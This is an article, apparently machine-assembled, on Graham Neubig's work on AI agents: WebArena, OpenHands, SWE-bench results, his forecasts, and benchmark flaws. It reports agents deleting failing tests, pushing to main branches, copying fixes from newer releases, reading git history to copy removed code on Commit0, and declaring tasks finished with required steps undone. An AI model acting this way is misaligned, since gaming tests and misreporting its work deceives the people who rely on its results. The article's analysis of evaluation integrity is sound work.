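# Graham Neubig on what AI agents can do, coding agents and the pace of progress

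## From web benchmarks to an open coding agent, 2023 to mid-2024

Graham Neubig is an associate professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text and code. He also co-founded All Hands AI and is its chief scientist. The company is behind OpenHands, an open-source program that uses language models to do software work. Because he sells coding agents as well as studying them, he has a stake in how good people think they are. He is also a heavy user, and said in Latent Space's *2024 in Agents* (2024), a podcast recording of a talk he gave that December, that he used them five to ten times a day.

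### What an agent is

An agent is a language model run in a loop. On its own, a model only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the agent framework, offers the model a set of actions, carries out the action the model writes, and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) call this growing record of actions and results the event stream in *OpenHands*, a paper with 24 authors, the last of whom is Neubig.

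Suppose a test in a shop's software checks that three items at $5 each come to $15. The test fails, and someone asks the agent to fix it.

1. The model writes a command that runs the test. The framework executes the command and returns the error: expected 15, got 10.
2. The model asks for the file that adds up the prices. The framework returns the code, in which the loop stops one item early.
3. The model writes a corrected line, and the framework saves it to the file.
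4. The model runs the test again. It passes, and the model issues a "finish" action, which ends the loop.

Nobody has to write that sequence down in advance. If the second run had produced a new error, it would have gone into the record and the model could have tried something else. OpenHands does all this inside a sandbox, an isolated copy of an operating system, so a bad command is less likely to damage the user's machine.

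In the Latent Space talk, Neubig's recipe for a reported bug that has no test yet is to first write a test that reproduces the bug, run it to make sure it fails, and only then repair the code and run the test again. The failing test gives the agent something to check its work against. A coding agent can easily get this kind of feedback, while a web agent, which runs the same loop by clicking and typing on web pages, often has to work out from the page whether anything has happened.

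### WebArena, then and now

The first agents Neubig helped to measure were web agents. In July 2023, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced *WebArena*, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems) built on working websites, in a paper with Neubig as the last of twelve authors. They objected that most existing test environments were cut-down imitations of real sites, and that many graded an agent by comparing its actions with a reference sequence, which penalised an agent that reached the goal by another route.

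The researchers went through about 200 examples from their own browser histories and built a site for each of the four most prominent categories: an online shop, a Reddit-style forum, a GitLab site for shared software development and the management pages of an online store. They filled the sites with data sampled from their real counterparts and added a map, a calculator, a scratchpad, a copy of English Wikipedia and some user manuals. Everything runs on a researcher's own machines and resets to the same starting state. Live websites change from week to week and try to block bots, which makes fair comparison over time nearly impossible.

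The 812 tasks come from 241 templates with slots to fill, such as creating an account on one site identical to the user's account on another. One of the harder tasks is to plan a route around Pittsburgh's art museums. The agent has to find the museums on Wikipedia, locate them on the map, and write the route into a file on GitLab. A few tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, the shop lists no telephone number, so an agent asked for it should report that the task can't be done.

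When the task is a question, the scorer compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. It may require an exact match, look for certain phrases, or ask GPT-4 whether the two answers mean the same thing, so that "2:58" can match "2h58min". When the task is to change something on a site, a short program checks whether the site ended up in the right state, whatever steps the agent took. For example, if the task was to ask on the forum whether one needs a car in New York, the program checks that the latest post is in the New York section and contains the question.

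The best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science graduate students, working on one task from each of 170 templates, completed 78.24%, averaging 110 seconds per task. About half of the students' failures came from misreading the request, giving an incomplete answer or leaving the work unfinished, so a careful person could score noticeably higher.

GPT-4's score depended a good deal on the wording of its instructions. When the prompt told it to stop if a task looked impossible, GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks and scored 11.70%. Deleting that instruction raised the score to 14.41%. Success on one task was also a poor predictor of success on similar tasks. Of 61 templates that Zhou and colleagues examined for consistency, GPT-4 solved every version of only four. In their example, the same template covers copying a single named code repository and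 copying all of Facebook's repositories, which takes many more steps.

By 2026 agents had nearly or fully closed the gap with people, depending on whose count you use. Steel, a vendor that keeps a public leaderboard of WebArena results, lists OpenAI's Operator at 58.1% in January 2025. The top entry in October 2026 was WebTactix, at 74.3% excluding 13 tasks, or about 73% over all 812. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gives 73.6% for its own model, 71.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 69.5% for GPT-5.5.

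A browser agent from the Japanese company NEC has the highest scores. In *cotomi Act*, Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues (2026) report 75.7% on the full set and 80.4% on the 179 tasks that they match to the human trial. The second figure is about four tasks above the human score of 78.2%. Three annotators checked every automatic verdict by hand, because the team had found that the scorer passed some failed attempts and failed some successful ones. The agent's results were therefore marked more carefully than the leaderboard entries, and I would not rely on a four-task lead over a human score from 2023.

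Part of the remaining gap comes from the test itself. *WebChoreArena* (2025), which introduced a harder successor, found faulty annotations or scoring problems in 134 of the 229 WebArena tasks it reviewed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited a small sample of 23 WebArena failures and found that five were acceptable answers. Scores in the mid-70s may therefore be close to the highest the automatic scoring allows. If so, WebArena is near saturation, the point at which a benchmark no longer separates good systems from better ones.

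Scores also depend heavily on the set-up around the model. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, ran GPT-5.5 on a 165-task subset with a limit of 15 or 25 actions per task. The automatic scorer passed between 26% and 31% of the runs, and human review raised that to between 35% and 38%. The same model scored 69.5% in the Qwen comparison. Raising the action limit made little difference, so much of the gap probably comes from the choice of tasks and from how each framework presents pages and prompts the model. The rise from 14% to the mid-70s over three years therefore reflects better frameworks as well as better models.

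Agents still have room to improve on harder tests. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), a successor to WebArena by a different group, has 20 sites and 300 tasks, some of which require listening to audio or watching video. It resets the sites before every task because, in the original, a change made during one task can carry over and spoil a later one. GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 share the best result, 62.3%.

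### From Devin to OpenHands

Neubig moved from testing agents to building a coding agent in public after the start-up Cognition AI demonstrated Devin, a closed-source agent presented as an AI software engineer, in March 2024. In *One Year of OpenHands*, Neubig (2025) dates the open-source response to March 12, when Binyuan Hui and Junyang Lin, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, created a project called OpenDevin. At first it contained only a README, the text file that describes a project.

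*From README to open source movement* (Hevesi, 2024), an oral history on the company's blog, gives the fullest account of the next few days. In it, Neubig recalls noticing that the project had a "ridiculous number of stars" (bookmarks from users of the code-hosting site GitHub) for something with no code. Hui and Lin wanted to start with an architecture diagram and a plan. Neubig offered instead to use Claude, Anthropic's language model, and "come up with an interface that looks like Devin tonight", and they agreed. His reason was momentum. He says that probably anybody could have made a first interface, but researchers tend to want to do it in two weeks and people in start-ups want to do it today.

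The episode is only modest evidence of what a language model could do in early 2024. Robert Brennan, another early contributor, remembers the result as a front end "kind of mocking out what Devin looked like", without a working agent yet. Neubig was an experienced programmer with a finished product to copy, and he doesn't say how much of Claude's code he had to repair. But Brennan thinks the mock-up made the project feel real enough for other people to join.

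Investors got in touch within a week or two. Three of the six people most involved founded the company: Brennan, Neubig and Xingyao Wang, then a doctoral student working on agents. Neubig still described the project as a volunteer effort that spring in Latent Space's *ICLR 2024 — Best Papers & Talks*, an episode recorded around a machine-learning conference. He appeared with Aman Sanger, a co-founder of the code-editor company Cursor. The conversation covered WebArena, Devin, planning in coding agents and the changing role of universities, and ended with a call for people to contribute to OpenDevin.

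The company's founding statement, *Introducing All Hands AI*, followed on July 15. In it, Neubig (2024) argues that software powers almost everything, so agents that write it will make software engineers faster and "possibly even" let people who aren't engineers build useful and complex applications. He also argues that everyone should be able to use and improve a technology this powerful. He says the volunteers needed a company because careful experiments and a polished product take full-time staff and computing power. The statement still uses the name OpenDevin; by October the project was called OpenHands.

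### A few general tools

One topic of the spring podcast was whether a web agent should click through pages as a person does or use an API, an interface through which one program requests data or actions from another. By December Neubig firmly favored APIs. He told the Latent Space audience that accuracy "goes way up" when agents use them, and that he instructs his own agent never to browse the GitHub website if it can call GitHub's API.

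The same preference runs through the design of OpenHands. A framework can give an agent a separate tool for each thing it might need to do, or it can give the agent a handful of general tools and let it write programs for the rest. OpenHands takes the second course. Neubig counted five or six tools: one that runs commands in a terminal, one that runs Python code, two for viewing and editing files, and a web browser. (He admitted to "cheating" by counting the browser as one, since it includes scrolling, clicking and typing.)

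In Neubig's example, an agent has to find out which of four countries, the United States, Japan, Germany or India, is the cheapest place to buy a particular phone. Suppose it has one tool that looks up a country's exchange and tax rates, another that looks up the phone's local price, and others for shipping and for adding up the total. With separate tool calls, the model requests Germany's rates, reads the result, requests Japan's, and so on through every country and every kind of cost. Neubig put the total at about 30 calls, and a moment later at 20. Each call is another round of the loop, in which the model has to read a longer record and carry the earlier figures forward correctly.

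An agent that can write code answers the question with one short program that calls the same lookup functions for each of the four countries, computes the totals and prints the lowest. If the program crashes, the model receives the error message and corrects the code. The saving is largest when the steps are known in advance, as they are here. When the agent has to read each result and use judgment to choose the next step, it can't put all the steps in one program.

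General tools also let the agent use software that programmers have already written. Python has free libraries for fetching web pages, extracting text from PDFs and drawing charts, and a model that has seen them in its training data can use them without any new tool. Wang and colleagues therefore add a special tool only when the model can't readily write the code itself, or when the job requires calling another model, for instance to transcribe speech. Neubig applied similar reasoning to the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to outside services. GitHub already has a documented API, he said, so a second interface for agents seemed partly redundant. He said agents differ from programmers but "they're not that different at this point", and added that he might change his mind.

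OpenHands does make some exceptions. Its file-editing tools borrow from SWE-agent, a coding agent whose developers had stressed the value of interfaces designed for models. It also adds short instructions to the prompt when certain words come up. Neubig wrote one for npm, a package manager for JavaScript, because npm's yes-or-no questions kept leaving the agent stuck for two minutes at a time. He prefers a single agent with good instructions to a team of specialised ones, because a single agent can more easily depart from a plan that has stopped working.

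Neubig, judging his own design, called the code-writing approach "instrumental to our success". Kerboua and colleagues' results on web tasks offer some outside support. Their three best systems run in the coding agents Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, and score between 60.7% and 62.3%. The best configurations of their generic web agent reach 30.3%. But the two groups of systems used different language models, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the tools.

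## The December 2024 estimates and forecasts, and how they turned out

By late 2024 OpenHands was at or near the top of the best-known test for coding agents. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) launched the test that August as a human-checked selection from an older benchmark, SWE-bench. The selection contains 500 issues (reported bugs or requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives the text of an issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. Tests that the agent can't see then check that the issue is resolved and that everything else still works.

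In *Deploying Autonomous Coding Agents*, a November talk to the MLOps Community of machine-learning engineers, Neubig (2024) reported a score of 53%, then the highest on the leaderboard, and called it "pretty amazing". He said his team was using agents for 30 to 50% of the pull requests (code changes submitted for review) on its own projects.

A month later, in the Latent Space talk, he gave a lower estimate, saying that an agent working alone finished 30 to 40% of the jobs he wanted done on his own projects. With his feedback, he put the share at 80 or 90%, still without his opening a code editor. These are the impressions of one expert user working on code he knew well, and he didn't say he had counted.

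### Why the score ran ahead of experience

A listener asked why the agent did worse on Neubig's projects than on the test. His main explanation was that the test's projects are popular, so every model had been trained on their code and, in some cases, on the individual issues. He thought this boosted the score only "by a little bit". But the gap is 13 to 23 percentage points, so either the effect is bigger than he thought or something else contributes.

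There is evidence for both. In the November talk, Neubig mentioned studies that found signs of overfitting in up to 20 to 30% of the solutions agents produced for SWE-bench. Removing that share from 53% leaves 37 to 42%, close to his own estimate, although a solution with such signs may still be good. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) later showed the leak directly. OpenAI's researchers used one model to question three others about the test, and all three could reproduce the original repair or exact wording from the issue for certain tasks. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the repair, including line numbers. Those models are newer than the ones Neubig was using, so the size of the effect in 2024 is still unknown.

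The other factor is that passing the tests is easier than satisfying the people who run a project. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. They also accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that the projects had merged, so METR scaled the results to allow for this. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, averaged over five models from 2024 and 2025. Some rejected changes were merely untidy, while others broke something else or didn't fix the fault.

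Neubig's lower estimate, 30 to 40%, has held up well. METR stresses that the agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to a review, which is the situation that estimate applies to. His 80 to 90% estimate is harder to check because it depends on how much feedback the user gives.

### What went wrong, and a bug with five possible causes

Another listener asked whether the failures followed a pattern. Neubig said that agents failed more often on tasks that looked harder, and that the biggest cause of failure was starting work before gathering enough information. For example, an agent would sometimes try to fix an automated GitHub workflow without first reading what the workflow did. Telling the agent to investigate first usually helped.

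Neubig's favorite example came from a small website he had built without writing any code himself, which tracks how much agents contribute to OpenHands. The program saved a cache file in one directory and looked for it in another. Neubig didn't know what was wrong and suspected a different part of the code. He asked the agent to list five possible causes in decreasing order of likelihood and examine all of them, and it found the fault. This is a single case, but Neubig gave the agent a method of searching and could not have steered it toward an answer he already had.

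Agents also asked for help when they didn't need it and kept going without it when they did. Neubig said this was true even of Claude, the model he rated highest. To measure the problem, his group was preparing a test made up of deliberately vague issues, such as "my screen doesn't work."

The simplest kind of web agent looks at a screenshot and picks a point to click, and in 2024 models often chose the wrong spot. Neubig recalled a story that Claude, while operating a computer, had started looking at pictures of Yellowstone National Park. People found this charmingly human, but he thought it had probably clicked on an advertisement by accident. OpenHands avoided the problem by giving the model a text description of the page's elements, or a plain-text version of the page when it only needed to read. Such errors were also why Neubig preferred APIs to browsing, and he suggested that every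 website might eventually need an API for agents.

In his November talk, Neubig described two more worrying habits. Agents tended to push changes straight to a project's main branch, the official copy of the code, and when he told an agent to make the tests pass, it sometimes deleted the failing ones. He was more worried about accidents like these than about deliberate misuse, and his remedies were a sandbox, narrow permissions and automatic checks on each action. Agents in 2026 still take shortcuts. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* reports that agents consistently cheated on one of its coding tests, for example by copying the fix from a newer release of the same software.

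### TheAgentCompany

Neubig complained in the talk that no benchmark tested coding and web browsing together, and promised one within a week or two. That benchmark, *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024, with Neubig as last author), simulates a software start-up. The company has its own sites for code, shared files, project management and chat, and language models play the colleagues. The 175 tasks cover programming, project management, finance, personnel and administration. In one, the agent must complete a section of a US tax form by finding figures in two files, reading the official instructions and messaging the finance director about two ambiguous questions.

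Each task has checkpoints worth points. An agent that completes them all scores 100%. Otherwise, it scores half the share of points it earned, so an unfinished task always scores below 50%. One programming task gives one point for copying a database program's code, three for building the program and two for starting the server. An agent that completes only the first two steps earns four of the six points and scores 33%.

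Claude 3.5 Sonnet, running in OpenHands, did best in the original paper, completing 24.0% of the tasks and scoring 34.4% with partial credit. A later version added Gemini 2.5 Pro, which completed 30.3%. Agents did better at programming than at administrative and financial work that most people would find easier. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because developers train models heavily on code, while office paperwork is mostly private. They had no money to test human workers, so nobody knows what a good employee would score.

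Several failures match Neubig's list. In one, a simulated colleague advised the agent to introduce itself to Chen Xinyi next, but the agent declared the task finished without doing so. In another, a welcome message covered the file-sharing site and the agent couldn't close it. In a third, the agent couldn't find the right person to ask, so it gave another user that person's name.

By September 2026 the best completion rate had doubled. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), a team mostly at Microsoft, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 174 of the tasks. It completed 50.6% when it could only type commands into a terminal. The team had repaired some faults in the simulated colleagues, such as missed messages, so part of the gain may come from a fairer test. With 60 purpose-built tools and no terminal, Opus 4.8 completed 24.1%, about what Claude 3.5 Sonnet had managed in 2024.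 This is good evidence for the few general tools that Neubig favored.

### Better, cheaper and steadier models

Neubig made several predictions to the Latent Space audience, though he said he doesn't like making them. He first predicted that every large developer would be training its models as agents, and that every large model would be a better agent by mid-2025. The main developers did move this way, though nobody can check whether every developer and model did. In July 2025 the SWE-bench team reported 65% on SWE-bench Verified from an agent framework of only 100 lines. Neubig's team had needed a far more elaborate framework to reach 53% eight months earlier, so most of the improvement must have come from the models.

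He also expected prices to fall and smaller models to compete, and bet that the high cost of running agents wouldn't last six months. Costs did fall, but more slowly than he expected. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $6.30 per task on TheAgentCompany. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a spring 2025 model, cost $4.20, which Xu and colleagues still called expensive. In tests by Mak and colleagues, Opus 4.8 cost an estimated $0.37, about a seventeenth of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cost.

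Smaller models have caught up less than one would expect from their prices. Snorkel AI combines eight hard benchmarks into one index, weighted by economic value. Gemini Flash 3.8, one of Google's smaller, faster models, is a serious competitor on this index but still clearly behind the leader, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scoring 16.9 against 23.6.

The third forecast was that models would follow instructions more reliably, need fewer hand-built workflows and get stuck in loops less often. In 2024 GPT-4o would keep repeating a failing action, while Claude tended to try something else. In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI reports that models now exhaust its generous limits only in "pathological cases" such as loops. Mak and colleagues found that exact repeats made up 0.3% of calls when agents had just a terminal and 16.2% when they had the purpose-built tools. The two figures aren't quite comparable,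 because a terminal command can hide a repeated operation.

Reliability has improved more slowly. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 three attempts at each of a set of general tasks. The model solved 91.3% of them at least once but only 75.2% all three times. Declaring a task complete without attempting all the required steps accounted for 14.2% of failures, and choosing the wrong tool for 2.5%. In 2024, the agent that never spoke to Chen Xinyi had also declared its task complete without attempting a required step.

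Neubig's forecast about users has been the least accurate. He thought programmers would probably all be using agents every day within months, or maybe a year. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 47% of developers said they used AI tools daily, and that figure includes chatbots and autocomplete as well as agents.

### Benchmarks that wore out

Neubig said that the benchmarks were too easy in 2023, so researchers built harder ones, and that the agents were too bad in 2024, so researchers built better ones. He predicted that the benchmarks would be too easy again in 2025. For 2026 he said, "I don't know. I didn't write AGI, but we'll see."

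He thought WebArena was already too easy because its tasks take a person about two minutes. That was premature, since these short tasks were still hard for agents, which didn't come close to the human score until 2026.

He was nearly right about SWE-bench Verified, which was losing relevance by late 2025. The Latent Space hosts noted that OpenAI had reported 71.7% for its o3 model by the end of December 2024, well above OpenHands. According to OpenAI, the best score was 74.9% around August 2025 and 80.9% in February 2026, when the company, the test's main sponsor, announced that it would stop reporting results. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, which has since retired the test as saturated, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in September 2026.

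But it failed in a way that Neubig's forecast didn't mention. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that o3 couldn't solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. In one case the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions, so a correct repair that didn't use that name would fail. OpenAI considers such tasks extremely difficult or impossible to solve. Yet a model that scores 97.0% on all 500 tasks fails only 15, so it must pass at least 67 of the 82. The engineers may have been too harsh, but more likely the models have information about these projects that isn't in the issues, which is the leak Neubig described.

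OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which reports that scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

Neubig also forecast that researchers would build better benchmarks, and they have. Cognition, the company behind Devin, launched *FrontierCode 2.0* in October 2026 to grade changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them, which addresses the gap METR measured. On Senior SWE-bench, Snorkel AI's test of senior-level engineering work, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 39.3%. In 2024, Neubig had suggested continually adding fresh issues that no model has seen and combining perhaps ten kinds of software work in one test. The OpenHands Index of January 2026 combines five kinds.

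### Agents that build agents

Neubig's last forecast was that progress would speed up, because "better agents will build better agents faster." This was already happening on a small scale, since OpenHands was contributing code to OpenHands. He also described Agent Workflow Memory, a method from a paper he co-wrote, in which an agent saves the steps of tasks it judges successful and reads them before starting later tasks. He reported a 22.5% improvement on WebArena after 40 examples.

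Most of the evidence in his favor comes from the companies that build the models. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude could handle the incremental work between major shifts in approach, and that people made fewer than 10% of the decisions about direction. Anthropic also said that no AI system yet designs its own successor without human help.

The Decoder also reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from fairly vague instructions (post-training is the later stage that shapes how a model behaves). But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places none of the three GPT-5.6 models at the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Staff impressions of their own speed deserve particular caution. METR (2026), which reviewed an Anthropic risk report that May, found that a survey of model use was little help in judging the level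 of risk, partly because such surveys rarely get well-calibrated answers.

Direct trials of agents as researchers are less encouraging. In earlier experiments by the AI company Prime Intellect, agents struggled to come up with new ideas, possibly because they focused too much on existing pull requests. So the company ran a new trial without internet access, using models that included Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Some models were far better than others at choosing experiments, running them and interpreting noisy results. But no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning ingredients all resembled ones already in the literature.

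Mak and colleagues encouraged agents to write reusable tools for later tasks. The agents did so, but their scores did not detectably improve, which is also evidence against the simplest form of the loop.

These findings are consistent if agents speed up the work of implementing and testing ideas more than they supply the ideas. A laboratory that can write, run and debug experiments faster will improve its models faster, even if people still choose most of the new methods. But Thomas Kwa of METR, giving a personal opinion, points out that faster coding has limited benefit when other work is the bottleneck. If a researcher spends half the week coding and the other half can't be shortened, even instant coding would at most double their output.

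## Wider tests and longer tasks, 2025 and 2026

SWE-bench Verified covers one kind of software work, fixing reported issues in Python projects. Programmers also build new software, write tests, work on user interfaces, and look up information. In January 2026 Neubig's company launched the OpenHands Index, a public leaderboard that scores language models on five kinds of work and records cost and running time.

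### The OpenHands Index

According to the launch post, signed by the OpenHands team, the company looked at what users of its cloud service asked agents to do, picked out several common areas and found a representative benchmark for each:

- **Issue resolution** uses SWE-bench Verified.
- **Greenfield development**, or building software from nothing, uses Commit0. The agent receives the skeleton of a Python library and has to write the missing code.
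- **Frontend development** uses a filtered version of SWE-bench Multimodal, which has issues from JavaScript projects, some of them illustrated with images or video.
- **Software testing** uses SWT-Bench, in which the agent writes a test that reproduces a reported bug.
- **Information gathering** uses GAIA, a set of questions that call for web searches, reading files and some reasoning.

The overall score is the plain average of the five scores. The post doesn't report how often users ask for each kind of work, so the equal weights are a convenience. For someone who mostly fixes bugs, the bug-fixing score is a better guide than the average.

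The first results covered nine models. On issue resolution, Claude Opus 4.5 and rivals such as GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek v3.2 were separated by only a small gap. Across all five kinds of work, Opus and Codex were well ahead of the rest. Opus came first in three and second in the other two. Codex was better at building software from scratch, where it worked twice as long as Opus. The wider test therefore showed clearer differences between models that had scored nearly the same on SWE-bench Verified, which was by then close to saturation.

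Three months later, *The OpenHands Index*, by Michelini and Neubig, ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first, with GPT-5.5 close behind. Claude was well ahead in software testing, GPT-5.5 led in information gathering, and both did well at building software from scratch. Michelini and Neubig called DeepSeek v3.2 "very solid" at a tenth of Claude's price. They also thought Claude was consistently a few months ahead of the trend.

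OpenHands published a snapshot of its leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, on June 2, 2026, and the scores support this. Claude Opus 4.8 leads with 71.9, followed by Opus 4.7 with 68.2, Opus 4.6 with 66.7 and GPT-5.5 with 65.9. No GPT model beat Opus 4.5, from November 2025, until GPT-5.4 in March 2026. GLM-5.1, an open model released in April, scores 58.2, slightly below Opus 4.5's 60.6. The snapshot is six months old, so it includes none of the models that lead in December 2026.

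Every model on the Index runs in OpenHands' own agent framework, which removes the differences in set-up that make many published scores hard to compare. But the Index doesn't measure how well a model works in its maker's own framework, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which is how many people use it. The Index is a guide to choosing a model for people who have already chosen OpenHands, and being able to switch models is one of the product's selling points.

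The framework also changes over time. Opus 4.5 ran on version 1.8.3 and Opus 4.8 on version 1.18.1, so some of the 11-point rise between them may come from improvements to OpenHands. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 ran on the same version, so the 1.5-point difference between them is a cleaner measure of progress between models, though it covers only ten weeks.

### Answers left in the history

Commit0 gives an agent a real library with most of the code removed, and the agent has to write it again. Developers keep such libraries in git, a program that stores every earlier version of a project. On February 20, Neubig (2026) disclosed in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* that the agents had been working on copies that still contained the full history. An agent could list the earlier versions, print the original code and copy it.

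Three researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Ziqian Zhong, Shashwat Saxena and Aditi Raghunathan, found the flaw with a tool they had built called Hodoscope. It writes a short description of each action an agent takes, groups similar descriptions together and picks out groups that are unique to certain models. One such group was commands for reading the git history. The researchers could analyze the agents' actions because OpenHands publishes complete records of its runs. The fix was to give the agent only the latest version of the project, and OpenHands then ran the test again.

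| Model | Old score | Corrected score | Old running time | New running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

A flaw like this can greatly distort a claim about progress. On the old scores, the newer of the two MiniMax models doubled its predecessor's result, from 25.0% to 50.0%. On the corrected scores, the increase was from 12.5% to 18.8%. All the scores in the table are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests a test of 16 libraries. If so, the correction reduced the gain from four libraries to one.

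For the same reason, the smaller drops are hard to interpret. Neubig took them as a sign that most models had used the history to some degree, but each of the other four models lost only two libraries, which could easily be luck. DeepSeek even finished faster after the correction, although losing a shortcut should slow a model down. The evidence is clearest for MiniMax-M2.5, which lost five libraries and took almost four times as long.

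The correction also weakens the January announcement's claim that DeepSeek "particularly shined" at building from nothing, since DeepSeek completes 18.8% of the libraries in the corrected results. The praise for GPT-5.2 Codex is better supported, since it still completes half of them.

Neubig blamed the benchmark and said MiniMax-M2.5 was still a capable model. That is fair judging by the model's other results, but the shortcut defeated the purpose of the task, and nobody had noticed it from the scores alone.

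### One agent with many tools

Building a whole library takes many steps that depend on one another, and one way to manage them is to divide the work among several agents. Neubig had argued against this in 2024 in *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, where he described multi-agent systems as having agents that differ in their language model, prompt or available actions.

Neubig's example was CodeR, a system in which five agents share a language model. A manager writes the plan, a "reproducer" writes code that triggers the bug, a "fault localizer" finds the files responsible, an editor changes them, and a verifier decides whether the issue is resolved.

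This works as long as the problem fits the structure. But if the verifier needs to search the files to check its answer, it can't, because only the fault localizer has the tools for that. Information also gets lost between agents. If the fault localizer passes on only a summary, the editor may lack a detail it needs. Finally, somebody has to maintain a separate prompt, and often separate code, for every agent.

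Neubig proposed giving all the tools to one agent with a strong general model. He admitted that the prompt was the tricky part, because combining all the specialist agents' instructions makes it longer and more expensive and can distract the model. He also accepted that specialists do well when their structure and tools suit the task. He allowed two clear exceptions, when one agent has access to privileged information and when agents act for different people.

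He was speaking partly from experience. OpenHands originally let one agent delegate work to another, and in April 2025 he said on the podcast Practical AI that it was somewhat surprising "how ineffective this paradigm ended up being." He said that a single agent with all the context could do most of the work, and that many separate agents were a burden to maintain. He limited the remark to software engineering and gave no measurements.

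Two months later, Soni, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced OpenHands-Versa in *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers*, a paper with Neubig as last author, to test how wide a range of tasks a single agent could handle. The agent kept OpenHands' coding tools and added a search service, a converter for files such as PDFs and slides, and a browser that shows the model screenshots with the buttons and links labelled. The search service was necessary because search engines kept blocking the agent with CAPTCHAs.

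With Claude Sonnet 4, this one agent resolved 34.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Multimodal, answered 51.2% of the GAIA questions and completed 33.1% of the tasks in TheAgentCompany, the simulated software start-up. It beat the best published results the team compared it with by 9.1, 1.3 and 9.1 percentage points, though the lead on GAIA, where the rivals were multi-agent systems, is close to a tie. Some of the improvement probably came from the newer language model.

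Soni and colleagues also concluded that leading multi-agent systems fail to generalize beyond their intended use, but their reasons have little to do with the number of agents. The systems they examined could not edit an existing file, only rewrite it from scratch, and two of the three had no terminal. A single agent with the same gaps would also be bad at fixing software. The paper is good evidence that one well-equipped agent can do varied work, but it doesn't show that several equally well-equipped agents would do worse.

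### Where several agents helped

The best-known result on the other side came out at almost the same time, when Anthropic published *How we built our multi-agent research system* on June 13, 2025. In the system, a lead agent sends several others to search for information in parallel. According to ZenML's summary of the report, *building production multi agent research systems with claude*, a team of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% in Anthropic's internal tests. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who had doubted that such systems were worth the trouble, wrote on his blog, "OK, I'm sold on multi-agent LLM systems now."

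ZenML adds that the system used about 15 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) as an ordinary chat, and that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore have come from doing more work, which the team made convenient.

The result is consistent with Neubig's remark about software, because agents that edit the same program interfere with each other, unlike agents that search the web. Jiayi Geng, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon, gives an example in a guest post on the OpenHands blog, *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026). One agent renames a function while another writes new code that calls it by the old name. Each change is correct by itself, but the combined program fails.

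### A manager and several engineers

Geng's post describes a paper of the same title, written with Neubig. Geng and Neubig (2026) try to solve the problem with methods human programmers already use. Their system, CAID, has a manager agent and several engineer agents, all built on OpenHands.

1. The manager studies the project and works out which parts depend on which. A part is ready to assign only when everything it depends on is finished and in the main copy of the code.
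2. The manager divides the ready work among the engineers. Files that depend on each other go to the same engineer, and each assignment names the file, the functions to write and what they rely on.
3. Each engineer works in a separate copy of the project, runs the relevant tests and fixes any failures before submitting the result.
4. The manager merges the result into the main copy. If it conflicts with somebody else's change, the engineer who submitted it has to fetch the latest version and sort out the conflict.
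5. The manager updates the plan and gives the engineer another task, or leaves it idle until more work is ready.

Geng and Neubig tried this with three language models on Commit0 and on PaperBench, in which agents reproduce the main contributions of a research paper. They used the cheaper version of PaperBench, in which another model grades the code and nobody runs the full experiments. The teams had four engineers on Commit0 and two on PaperBench.

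| Test | Model | One agent | Team | Cost of team | Time of team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2% | 63.3% | 2.0× | 1.2× |
| PaperBench | MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5% | 36.1% | 2.4× | 1.2× |
| PaperBench | GLM 4.7 | 38.0% | 45.4% | 1.7× | 1.2× |
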